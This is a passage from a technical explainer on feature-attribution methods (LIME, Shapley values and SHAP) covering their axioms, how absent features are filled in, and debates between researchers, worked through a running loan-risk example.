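The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without LIME's explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially since the repeated questions suggested that something was wrong. The flaw was also unusually easy to see once a picture highlighted it. The experiment shows that LIME can reveal a crude shortcut to people who already know what shortcuts are. The classifier's accuracy on pictures of wolves in snow would not have revealed it.

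### The choice of neighbourhood

LIME's weights can depend on the width of the neighbourhood. In the saturation example, if every sample near x = 2 is above 1, the output is always 1 and LIME gives the feature a weight of zero. The weight is nonzero only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include samples below 1, where the output changes with x.

The loan model shows how much the width can matter. Suppose that we switch the applicant's three features on and off in all eight combinations and let D² be the number switched off. The best-fitting linear model then has these coefficients, in percentage points:

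| Width σ | Missed payment | High debt | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 26.9 | 0 |
| very large | 35.0 | 25.0 | 0 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME nearly reproduces the gradient of 50 and 40. With a very wide one, it gives the additive formula from the previous section, which puts the applicant's risk at 62.5 percent instead of 70. Each row is correct for its own σ, and nothing about the applicant or the bank's model determines which width is right. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the linear model fits the samples. That would warn them of a bad fit, but in a narrow neighbourhood the linear model can fit almost perfectly and still miss how the bank's model behaves further away.

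### Averaging over subsets of features

An older line of work started from game theory. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) treated the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their joint payoff. The method measures how much each feature adds to every subset of the others. This solves the problem of two features when either is enough on its own. If the output is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, and both features equal 1, whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets one half when averaged over both orders. This average over orders is the Shapley value, which SHAP is based on.

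Computing the contributions exactly requires going through every subset of the features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the contributions from a sample. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) presents a version of their method for any classification or regression model, and stresses that the method accounts for interactions and redundant features because it varies all subsets. Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick proposed in 2016, also averages over the orders in which features can change. The same year, Lundberg and Lee extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method to cover several newer methods, and argued that DeepLIFT can serve as a fast approximation to the Shapley value.

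### Too many methods in 2017

By 2017 an analyst could choose between gradients, gradient times input, several versions of LRP and DeepLIFT, LIME with any kernel width, and averages over subsets of features. It was hard to say which was best, because nobody had the true attributions to compare the results with.

One way to test these methods was to erase the features they ranked highest. Shrikumar and her coauthors tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6 by erasing up to a fifth of the pixels, and DeepLIFT with RevealCancel chose the pixels best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to the researchers that saturation was uncommon in this network. On artificial DNA sequences, however, using RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier results than combining it with the Rescale rule, so they could not recommend one DeepLIFT setting for every task.

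Sundararajan and his coauthors doubted that tests of this kind could show whether an explanation is correct. A photograph with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another test checks whether the highlighted pixels fall on the object, but a correct explanation will fail it if the model uses the background, as the husky classifier used the snow.

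Sundararajan and his coauthors proposed to state in advance which properties an attribution must have, and to judge methods by them. This rules out some methods but does not always leave only one. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature all the credit. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be changed from the baseline gives each half. Shrikumar and her coauthors had called the first kind of answer misleading, but Sundararajan and his coauthors thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

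## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP takes its rule for dividing a prediction from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a group's earnings among its members, even when some of them achieve more with others than alone. The lecture slides *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees take part. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

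### Averaging over every order

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a value function v. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and v(S) is what it earns without the others. For a predictive model, v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are absent. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an analyst must choose a stand-in for it, and the choice can change every feature's share of the prediction. The simplest option for the loan model is to set absent features to 0, which makes the baseline an applicant with no problems. The risk is then 10 percent with no features present, 30 percent with a alone, 20 percent with b alone and 70 percent with both, and adding c changes none of these.

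A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the output when the feature joins it. The Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features can join. The applicant's missed payment (a), high debt (b) and recent move (c) can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Recent move (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
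| a, b, c | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 0 |

The 60 points between the applicant's risk and the baseline therefore divide into 35, 25 and 0. As a formula, the share of player i is

φᵢ = (1 / n!) Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

where the sum runs over all n! orders π, and Pᵢ(π) is the set of players who join before i.

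Many orders repeat the same comparison. In the first two rows of the table, for example, the missed payment joins an empty coalition both times. Grouping the repeats gives an equivalent formula with one term per coalition:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, since they can join in |S|! different orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players. The missed payment joins no one, b, c, or both, so its share is

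20/3 + 50/6 + 20/6 + 50/3 = 35

With ten features, this formula needs 512 terms for each feature, while the other needs 3,628,800.

Paying on time would have lowered an applicant's risk by 50 points or by 20, depending on her debt. The missed payment's share is the average of these two effects, 35 points, so it does not equal the effect of any single change.

### Why four axioms leave one solution

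Shapley derived his rule from conditions that a fair division should meet. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. For attributions, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
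- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two.

These leave only one solution because any game is a sum of simpler games, each worth a fixed amount when every member of a particular group is present and nothing otherwise. The loan formula already has this form. One game is worth 20 points if a is present, another is worth 10 if b is present, and a third is worth 30 if both are. In the third game, c is a dummy and gets nothing. Since a and b are interchangeable in that game, they get equal shares by symmetry, and each share must be 15 by efficiency. By additivity, the missed payment then gets 20 + 15 = 35 points and the debt gets 10 + 15 = 25.

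The four axioms determine every step, so any rule that satisfies them must give these numbers. The same argument works for a model with n features, though it may need up to 2ⁿ − 1 simple games, some with negative payments. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features that take part in it.

If we drop any one axiom, other rules become possible:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | a | b | c |
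|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Give each feature its contribution when it joins last | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Symmetry | Use only the order a, b, c | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Dummy | Divide the total equally among all features | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Additivity | Divide the total equally among features that are not dummies | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Some models have several outputs. Biccari and his coauthors trained a network on 75 blood and clinical measurements from 15,931 people to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score together. They prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms has to explain each output separately, even though the network computes all three from shared intermediate features.

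### The 2017 framework

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied the Shapley value to predictions years before SHAP. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee argued that several methods that looked quite different were producing the same kind of explanation. They defined an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and a function hₓ turns the list of ones and zeros back into an input the model accepts. One z′ᵢ can stand for many raw inputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) cuts a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into quarters and blacks out the absent ones, leaving four features instead of 65,536.

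For the loan applicant, the Shapley explanation is g = 10 + 35z′ₐ + 25z′_b. It matches the model's predicted risk when all her features are present (70 percent) and when none are (10 percent). With only the missed payment present, it gives 45 percent, while the model gives 30 percent.

Lundberg and Lee placed six existing methods in this class:

| Method | What an absent feature becomes | Where the shares come from |
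|---|---|---|
| LIME | an averaged-out patch or a missing word | a linear model fitted to altered copies |
| DeepLIFT | its reference value | multipliers passed back through the network |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | zero | relevance passed back through the network |
| Shapley regression values | a feature left out of training | models retrained on every subset of features |
| Shapley sampling values | values drawn from the training data | a sample of Shapley comparisons |
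| Quantitative Input Influence | values drawn from the data | nearly the same sampling |

Belonging to the class is a weak requirement, because any list of shares can take this form once we add a constant. Lundberg and Lee therefore stated three properties that the shares should have. Local accuracy requires g to equal the model's output for the case being explained. Missingness requires a share of zero for any feature absent from that case, and all six methods satisfy it. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that feature's share does not fall.

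Suppose the bank raises the interaction in its formula from 30 points to 40. The missed payment still adds 20 points for applicants with low debt, but it now adds 60 instead of 50 for those with high debt. Its share therefore cannot fall under the consistency property, and its Shapley value rises from 35 to 40.

Consistency also means that two networks with the same outputs must get the same attributions. Each feature makes the same contributions in both networks, so its share in one can't be smaller than its share in the other. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule violates this for the two equivalent networks in the previous section, whereas the Shapley value gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LIME can instead violate local accuracy, as it does when a very wide neighbourhood puts the loan applicant's risk at 62.5 percent. Integrated Gradients, which is not among the six, also violates consistency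 because it uses the model's outputs for partly changed features, which don't correspond to any coalition.

Only the Shapley value has all three properties, according to Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the game in which v(S) is the model's average output given the known values of the features in S. The constant φ₀ is therefore the average prediction over a population, not the prediction for an applicant with no problems.

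### The missing axiom

Theorem 1 is false as stated. Lundberg and Lee drew on Peyton Young's 1985 result, which derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and a condition like consistency, without additivity or the dummy axiom. But they claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and absent features are set to 0. The Shapley value gives each feature one third. Another rule adds the features in one fixed order and gives each feature its contribution in that order, so the last feature gets the whole output of 1. This rule doesn't satisfy symmetry, but it satisfies local accuracy because the contributions add up to the output. It also satisfies consistency, because if none of a feature's contributions falls when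 the model changes, its contribution in that order doesn't fall either.

Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that restores symmetry as a fourth condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still states the original version, with three conditions. The correction doesn't change any SHAP values, because Lundberg and Lee's formula already treats the features symmetrically. But anyone who relies on the theorem has to defend symmetry too, and there can be reasons to reject it. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a proposal to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. If high debt usually leads to missed payments, an analyst might prefer this approach to treating the two features alike.

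Even the corrected theorem applies only once an analyst has chosen a value function. Each way of making features absent defines a different game with its own Shapley values, and Sundararajan and Najmi think this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. That seems too strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the output once the game is fixed, although it provides no basis for choosing the game.

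### Two tests of intuition

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people would divide credit as the Shapley value does. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to assign credit in two invented situations.

In the first study, 30 people had to divide the sickness score of a patient with a fever and a cough between the two symptoms. The score was 2 for a patient with both symptoms, 5 for only one, and 0 for neither. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 points and the other takes away 3, so the Shapley value of each is (5 − 3) / 2 = 1.

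In the second, 52 people read about three men who earned money based on the highest score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so the profit was $5. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second man and $1 if he joins after him, an average of $3. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after, an average of $2. The third never adds anything. The Shapley values are therefore $3, $2 and $0.

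Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But they show only the most common answer to each question, not how many people gave it.

The sickness question is also a weak test of the Shapley value, because the two symptoms play identical roles and any symmetric rule whose shares add up to 2 gives each symptom 1. The profit question is more informative, because an equal split between the two men who contributed would give each $2.50, which differs from the Shapley value's division.

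Both questions test whether a division agrees with intuition on a toy problem. The participants already knew the full rule, so the studies cannot show whether SHAP values help anyone understand a real model whose rule nobody can follow. A division that seems fair can also mislead. In the sickness score example, each symptom's share is positive, which suggests that curing the cough would lower the score, but curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

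### Do fairness axioms suit explanation?

Features have no claim to fair treatment, as people dividing a profit might, so the axioms are worth keeping only if they make explanations more useful. Kumar and colleagues doubt that they do and are especially critical of additivity. They argue that the sum of two games has no special meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient".

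Their main example is a model that multiplies its features together. Suppose there are two independent features, each with an average of 0, and we replace an absent feature with its average. The output is 0 unless both features are present, so each feature's Shapley value is always half the prediction. If the features are 100 and 0.01, the prediction is 1 and each share is 0.5. These equal shares don't show which feature has the greater effect on the prediction. Raising the first by 1 would add only 0.01, while raising the second by 1 would add 100.

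But dropping additivity creates a similar problem for simpler models, as Kumar and her coauthors concede. The rule in the last row of the axiom table divides the total equally among all features that are not dummies. If the loan formula had no interaction and were just 10 + 20a + 10b, that rule would give the missed payment and the debt 15 points each, although one plainly adds twice as much as the other. The Shapley value gives 20 and 10. For any linear model with independent features, it gives feature i its coefficient times its distance from the average:

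φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by arguing that a list of attributions forces a model into a sum, so the attributions should preserve any sum the model already contains. Many models contain one. The output of a boosted-tree model, for instance, is the sum of its trees' outputs. With a fixed baseline, each feature's Shapley value for the whole model is therefore the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

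Completeness also makes shares easier to compare. The shares of 35 and 25 are in percentage points of default risk, and they add up to exactly the 60 points being explained. A loan officer can compare them with each other or with another applicant's shares from the same baseline. A method without completeness could give each feature its contribution when it joins last, but those contributions of 50 and 40 add up to 90 because they count the interaction twice.

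To satisfy completeness, SHAP divides the 30 shared points between the two features, even though neither produces them alone. An applicant with the same features would get the same shares from the additive formula 10 + 35a + 25b, so a reader cannot tell from the shares whether the model contains an interaction. Reporting interactions separately avoids this, but makes the explanation longer.

Kumar and her coauthors' other objections are about what people want from an explanation. They cite social science research finding that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. If the loan applicant asks why her risk is 70 percent rather than 20, the answer is her missed payment, which accounts for all 50 points. The Shapley value averages this answer with answers to other questions, such as why someone with low debt has a risk of 30 percent rather than 10, so the result of 35 points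 doesn't answer either question.

They illustrate the problem with a species of beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations and develops at the right temperature, losing either mutation alone wouldn't change the outcome, so people would cite the temperature when comparing this beetle with one whose wings stayed short. If we give long wings a value of 1 and count the temperature and both mutations as absent in the baseline, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. It ranks the temperature first, as people would, but gives a third of the credit to mutations that people would leave out of a short answer. Kumar and her coauthors object to this kind of split, though it seems reasonable for a reader who wants to know everything the outcome depended on.

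Nor do the shares say what to change. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x varies across the population in a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. A score of 2 is the highest possible, so any change in x would lower it. But because her x is above average and has a positive Shapley value, she might wrongly conclude that raising it further would help.

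Other objections to Shapley values come from logic. A decision can be explained by a rule that guarantees it and contains no unnecessary conditions. A feature is then irrelevant if it appears in no such rule for the case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes/no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

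For example, suppose a bank approves any applicant who has a guarantor or has no debt. If an applicant has both a guarantor and debt, the guarantor alone is enough for approval, so her debt is irrelevant in this sense. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and use a baseline with no guarantor and no debt, the Shapley value is +1/2 for the guarantor and −1/2 for the debt. The debt gets a share because adding it before the guarantor would change the approval to a refusal. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that some coalitions should not count when we explain a decision, although they all count in game theory.

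Whether the debt should get a share depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she asks what secured her loan, the guarantor alone answers her question. But an explanation of what counted for and against her should include the debt, because without the guarantor it would have led to a rejection.

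## What it means to remove a feature

The loan examples so far have treated an absent feature as a zero, meaning no missed payment, no debt or no guarantor. Zero works for a yes/no feature but would be strange for age or blood pressure. The rule for replacing absent features determines the value function v(S), and the Shapley value is unique only once the analyst has chosen that function. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this choice is often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution.

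### Three ways to fill the gap

Let x be the case to explain and X a case drawn at random from the population. We write x_S for the case's own values of the features in S, and use "rest" for all the other features. The simplest value function takes the absent features from a single baseline, one reference case x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

The marginal expectation takes them from randomly drawn members of the population, whatever the values of the features in S, and averages the outputs (E stands for the average):

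v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional expectation averages only over members of the population who match the case on the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Many papers call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold.

Suppose that half of the bank's past borrowers had neither a missed payment nor high debt, 30 percent had only a missed payment, 20 percent had both, and none had high debt alone. Recent moves were unrelated to either problem. An applicant has both problems, so the model predicts a 70 percent risk for her. If we know about her missed payment (a) but not her debt (b), a baseline of no problems gives 30 percent. The marginal version uses the rate of high debt among all borrowers, 20 percent, which gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 percent. The conditional version uses the rate among borrowers with a missed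 payment, 40 percent, which gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 percent.

| | Single baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with no features | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| v with a only | 30 | 38 | 46 |
| v with b only | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| v with both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Share of missed payment (a) | 35 | 17.5 | 9 |
| Share of high debt (b) | 25 | 24.5 | 33 |

The recent move gets no points in any column. The missed payment ranks first with the single baseline but second in the other two columns. Its conditional share is only 9 points because every borrower with high debt has also missed a payment, so once we know the debt is high, the missed payment adds no information.

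The marginal shares are averages of single-baseline shares. The applicant's shares are 35 and 25 against a borrower with no problems, 0 and 40 against one with only a missed payment, and 0 and 0 against one with both problems. Weighting these by 50, 30 and 20 percent gives the marginal shares, 17.5 and 24.5. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Datta, Sen and Zick's method differs slightly because it draws each absent feature separately. Here, that would create borrowers with high debt but no missed payment, which would lower the average risk from 28 to 25 percent, so the shares would add up to 45 points instead of 42.

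A single baseline lets the analyst choose the comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant may prefer a baseline with her own age, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what she can change. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use single baselines to explain FinBERT, a language model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. They compare a sentence about "strong earnings for this quarter", which scores 0.94, with a bland one about a "financial statement for this year", which scores −0.04. The word "strong" gets 0.95 of the 0.98 difference. They prefer single-baseline Shapley values to other Shapley variants because they satisfy more axioms, and to Integrated Gradients because it requires inputs that vary continuously, which words don't.

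### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. If the features are correlated, they can disagree even about a model that simply returns its first feature:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Suppose that both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. Among cases with a given x₂, the average x₁ is then 0.8x₂. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

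| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ adds 1 whether it joins first or second, so its share is 1 and x₂'s is 0. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, an average of 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, an average of 0.4. So x₂ gets 40 percent of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. For the input (0, 1), where the output equals the average, the conditional shares are −0.4 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂.

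*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why this result does not violate the dummy axiom, under which a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the game v, not to the model f, and in the conditional game x₂ adds something because knowing x₂ improves a guess about x₁. The uniqueness theorem still holds, but it does not guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets a share of zero.

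Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a model trained on real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to the records of 442 patients, using a method that sets many coefficients to zero. Of the ten features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The conditional version gave nonzero shares to the seven unused features, while the single-baseline version gave them zero.

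The conditional version can also give a feature's share the wrong sign. In one of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. When x is 1, the conditional share of y is about +16 if y is 0 and about −8 if y is 1, although raising y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so it indicates a high output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also list additivity among the properties that conditional shares lose, but their example compares different sets of players. They explain y² with y as the only player and x with x as the only player, then explain the sum with both. If both features are players in all three cases, the conditional shares for the two models add up to those for the sum. The example shows that adding an unused feature to the list of players can change the shares of the others.

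Sparse data causes a separate problem. The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the model's outputs over the training cases that match on the known features. But when measurements are precise, a case may share no value with any other. Any one feature then identifies the case, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference from the average, and all features end up with equal shares whatever the model does. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features got identical shares. Counting near matches as matches avoids this, but the shares then depend on how close a match must be. A better estimate of the conditional distribution would fix the sparsity problem, but unused features could still get credit, as they do in the bell-curve example, which uses the exact distribution.

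### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version also has a problem, because it runs the model on combinations of features that may not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census records, where the method can combine one person's "never married" with another's "husband". The model wasn't trained on such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

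In the loan example, the marginal value of 45 for high debt alone is the average of 70 and 20. The 20 is the model's prediction for a borrower with high debt and no missed payment, a kind of borrower the bank has never had. As an earlier section noted, the formula 10 + 20a + 40b fits the bank's records equally well but predicts 50 percent for that borrower. Switching to it changes the marginal shares from 17.5 and 24.5 to 10 and 32. The conditional shares are 9 and 33 under both formulas, because calculating them uses only predictions for kinds of borrower the bank has had.

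A single baseline can also create unrealistic inputs. Some of Chen and Guo's comparisons use the sentence "The company reported strong financial statement", which few people would write. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye and his coauthors object that splicing data points together creates unrealistic inputs too, and they recommend learning the conditional expectation from the data instead.

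Whether this dependence on unreal inputs is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. The two loan formulas are different models, and they would give different predictions if someone with high debt alone applied. An auditor might want the explanation to reflect this difference, but a researcher who wants to learn about default from the records would not.

### Changing an input and learning a fact

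Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, debt and missed payments may influence each other or have a common cause, such as losing a job. Inside the computer, the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. An analyst who types a different debt figure into the model does not change the applicant's payment record. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) means setting a variable from outside, the effect of fixing the inputs in S is

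E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the marginal value function. The absent features keep their correlations with one another but lose any connection with the features in S. The analyst needs no theory about what causes debt.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but their software replaced it with the marginal one as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and his coauthors think the software computed the right quantity but that Lundberg and Lee gave the wrong justification for it. They wrote their paper partly to stop others from changing the software to use the conditional expectation.

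One such improvement, from *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), starts from the idea that v(S) should resemble the model's prediction when we know only the features in S. The best guess by squared error is the conditional expectation. If a loan officer knows only that an applicant has high debt, the bank's records imply that she has also missed a payment and that the model will put her risk at 70 percent. The marginal figure of 45 percent would be a poor guess. Real features are rarely independent, so Aas and colleagues warn that the usual approximation, which assumes independence, can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

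"Wrong" here means far from the conditional Shapley values, so these errors would not matter to someone who wants the marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They tested both versions on linear models, including models trained on smartphone sensor data, and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal version came much closer, but this was almost inevitable because that formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

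### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general. The marginal version is suited to describing what a particular model does with its inputs, and the conditional version to describing how the features in the data relate to the outcome. Chen and his coauthors illustrate each use with an experiment on a linear model.

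For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, because some of the features that the conditional ranking placed near the top had little or no effect on the model.

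This result also follows almost directly from the definitions, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal Shapley value from the score. The experiment also changes one feature at a time, whereas a real applicant who pays off a debt will probably change several. The experiment shows which inputs drive the bank's score, but not what would happen to a borrower who followed the advice.

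The second experiment tests the conditional version more fairly because the correct answer doesn't come from either definition. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and invented a drug response equal to the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes' measurements plus random noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, even if it picks the wrong one. Ranking the genes by average conditional share recovered more of the 40 than ranking by average marginal share, because the conditional version gives some credit to the ignored genes, which a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want on the list.

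Changing the model to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, recovered a similar number of genes with marginal shares. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional version took six hours on a laptop. This suggests that a scientist can sometimes deal with correlation when training the model and keep the simpler attribution method.

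Giving credit to unused features can also help detect bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional version gave it a share of the credit because it is correlated with features that were inputs. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model, the same calculation can show that other features still carry information about it, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis could show this too. But a reader who doesn't know which version produced the share might accuse the lender of feeding ethnicity directly into the model.

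### Putting causes before effects

The conditional version accounts for correlations between features but not for which feature causes which. Frye and his coauthors think that if one feature causes another, it may deserve the credit for the influence it has through that other feature. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry axiom, and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. An analyst can also reverse the order to favour immediate causes over root causes. The method does not require a complete causal theory, since features whose causal order is unknown can still be added in every possible order.

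Frye and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. With the marginal version, marital status ranked well above relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". With the conditional version, the two tied because they are so closely correlated. They then tested an asymmetric version, which required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features. Sex went from a small share to the largest, with no change to the network, because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. The marginal result is more useful for showing which inputs the network relies on, and the asymmetric result for estimating how much of its accuracy could be traced back to sex.

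A different approach changes the value function instead of the order. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes causal Shapley values, which are based on what the model would output if someone intervened on a feature in the world and its effects followed. Janzing's intervention acts only on the model's inputs, whereas this one also changes any other features that the first feature causes.

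The model that returns x₁ shows how much the causal direction matters. The table gives the shares of x₁ and x₂ for the input (1, 1), with the averages as the single baseline:

| Version | Question it answers | If x₂ causes x₁ | If x₁ causes x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | How does the output change as inputs switch from the reference case's values to this one's? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Marginal | How does the output change as we set inputs and let the rest vary as in the population? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
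| Conditional | How does our best guess of the output change as we learn the features? | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | How does that guess change if we learn causes before effects? | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 |
| Causal | How does the expected output change as we intervene on features in the world? | 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

If an unrecorded third factor causes both features, the causal shares are 1 and 0, because forcing x₂ to change does not change x₁. The asymmetric shares are then 0.6 and 0.4, since neither feature comes before the other.

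Sun and colleagues object to both causal approaches. With asymmetric values, a cause always joins before its effects, so it gets no credit for what it achieves in combination with them. Causal Shapley values can credit an effect with a change that came from its cause. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus a part of its own, and x₁ is 0.2 and x₂ is 0.8. Only 0.6 of x₂ is its own, but an intervention that sets x₂ to 0.8 treats all 0.8 as its own. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats each causal link as a player, so it can switch off the effect of x₁ on x₂ while leaving the direct effect of x₁ on the output. They prove that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential, but as with Shapley's axioms, this is a reason to use the method only if one wants those properties.

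*cc-Shapley* (2026), another such variant, likewise argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. All these variants depend on causal knowledge that is often missing. A bank may not know whether debt leads to missed payments, missed payments lead to debt, or a lost job leads to both. In the table, reversing one arrow changes the asymmetric share of x₂ from 0.8 to 0, and the model's outputs can't show which direction is right.

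## How SHAP values are computed

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, the rest of the calculation is arithmetic, but it usually takes far too long. A model with M features has 2^M coalitions, which is over a billion for thirty features. At one millisecond per coalition, explaining a single prediction would take more than twelve days, and each additional feature would double the time.

Researchers usually measure the computation in queries, where one query finds v(S) for one coalition. In the marginal version, v(S) is an average over cases drawn from the data, so one query may require running the model dozens of times. An analyst can use fewer queries by estimating the shares from a sample of coalitions. Some kinds of model also have a faster exact method.

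### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over feature orders, so we can estimate it from a random sample of them. For each sampled order, we start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. With thirty features, each order needs 29 new queries, because all orders share the empty and the full coalition.

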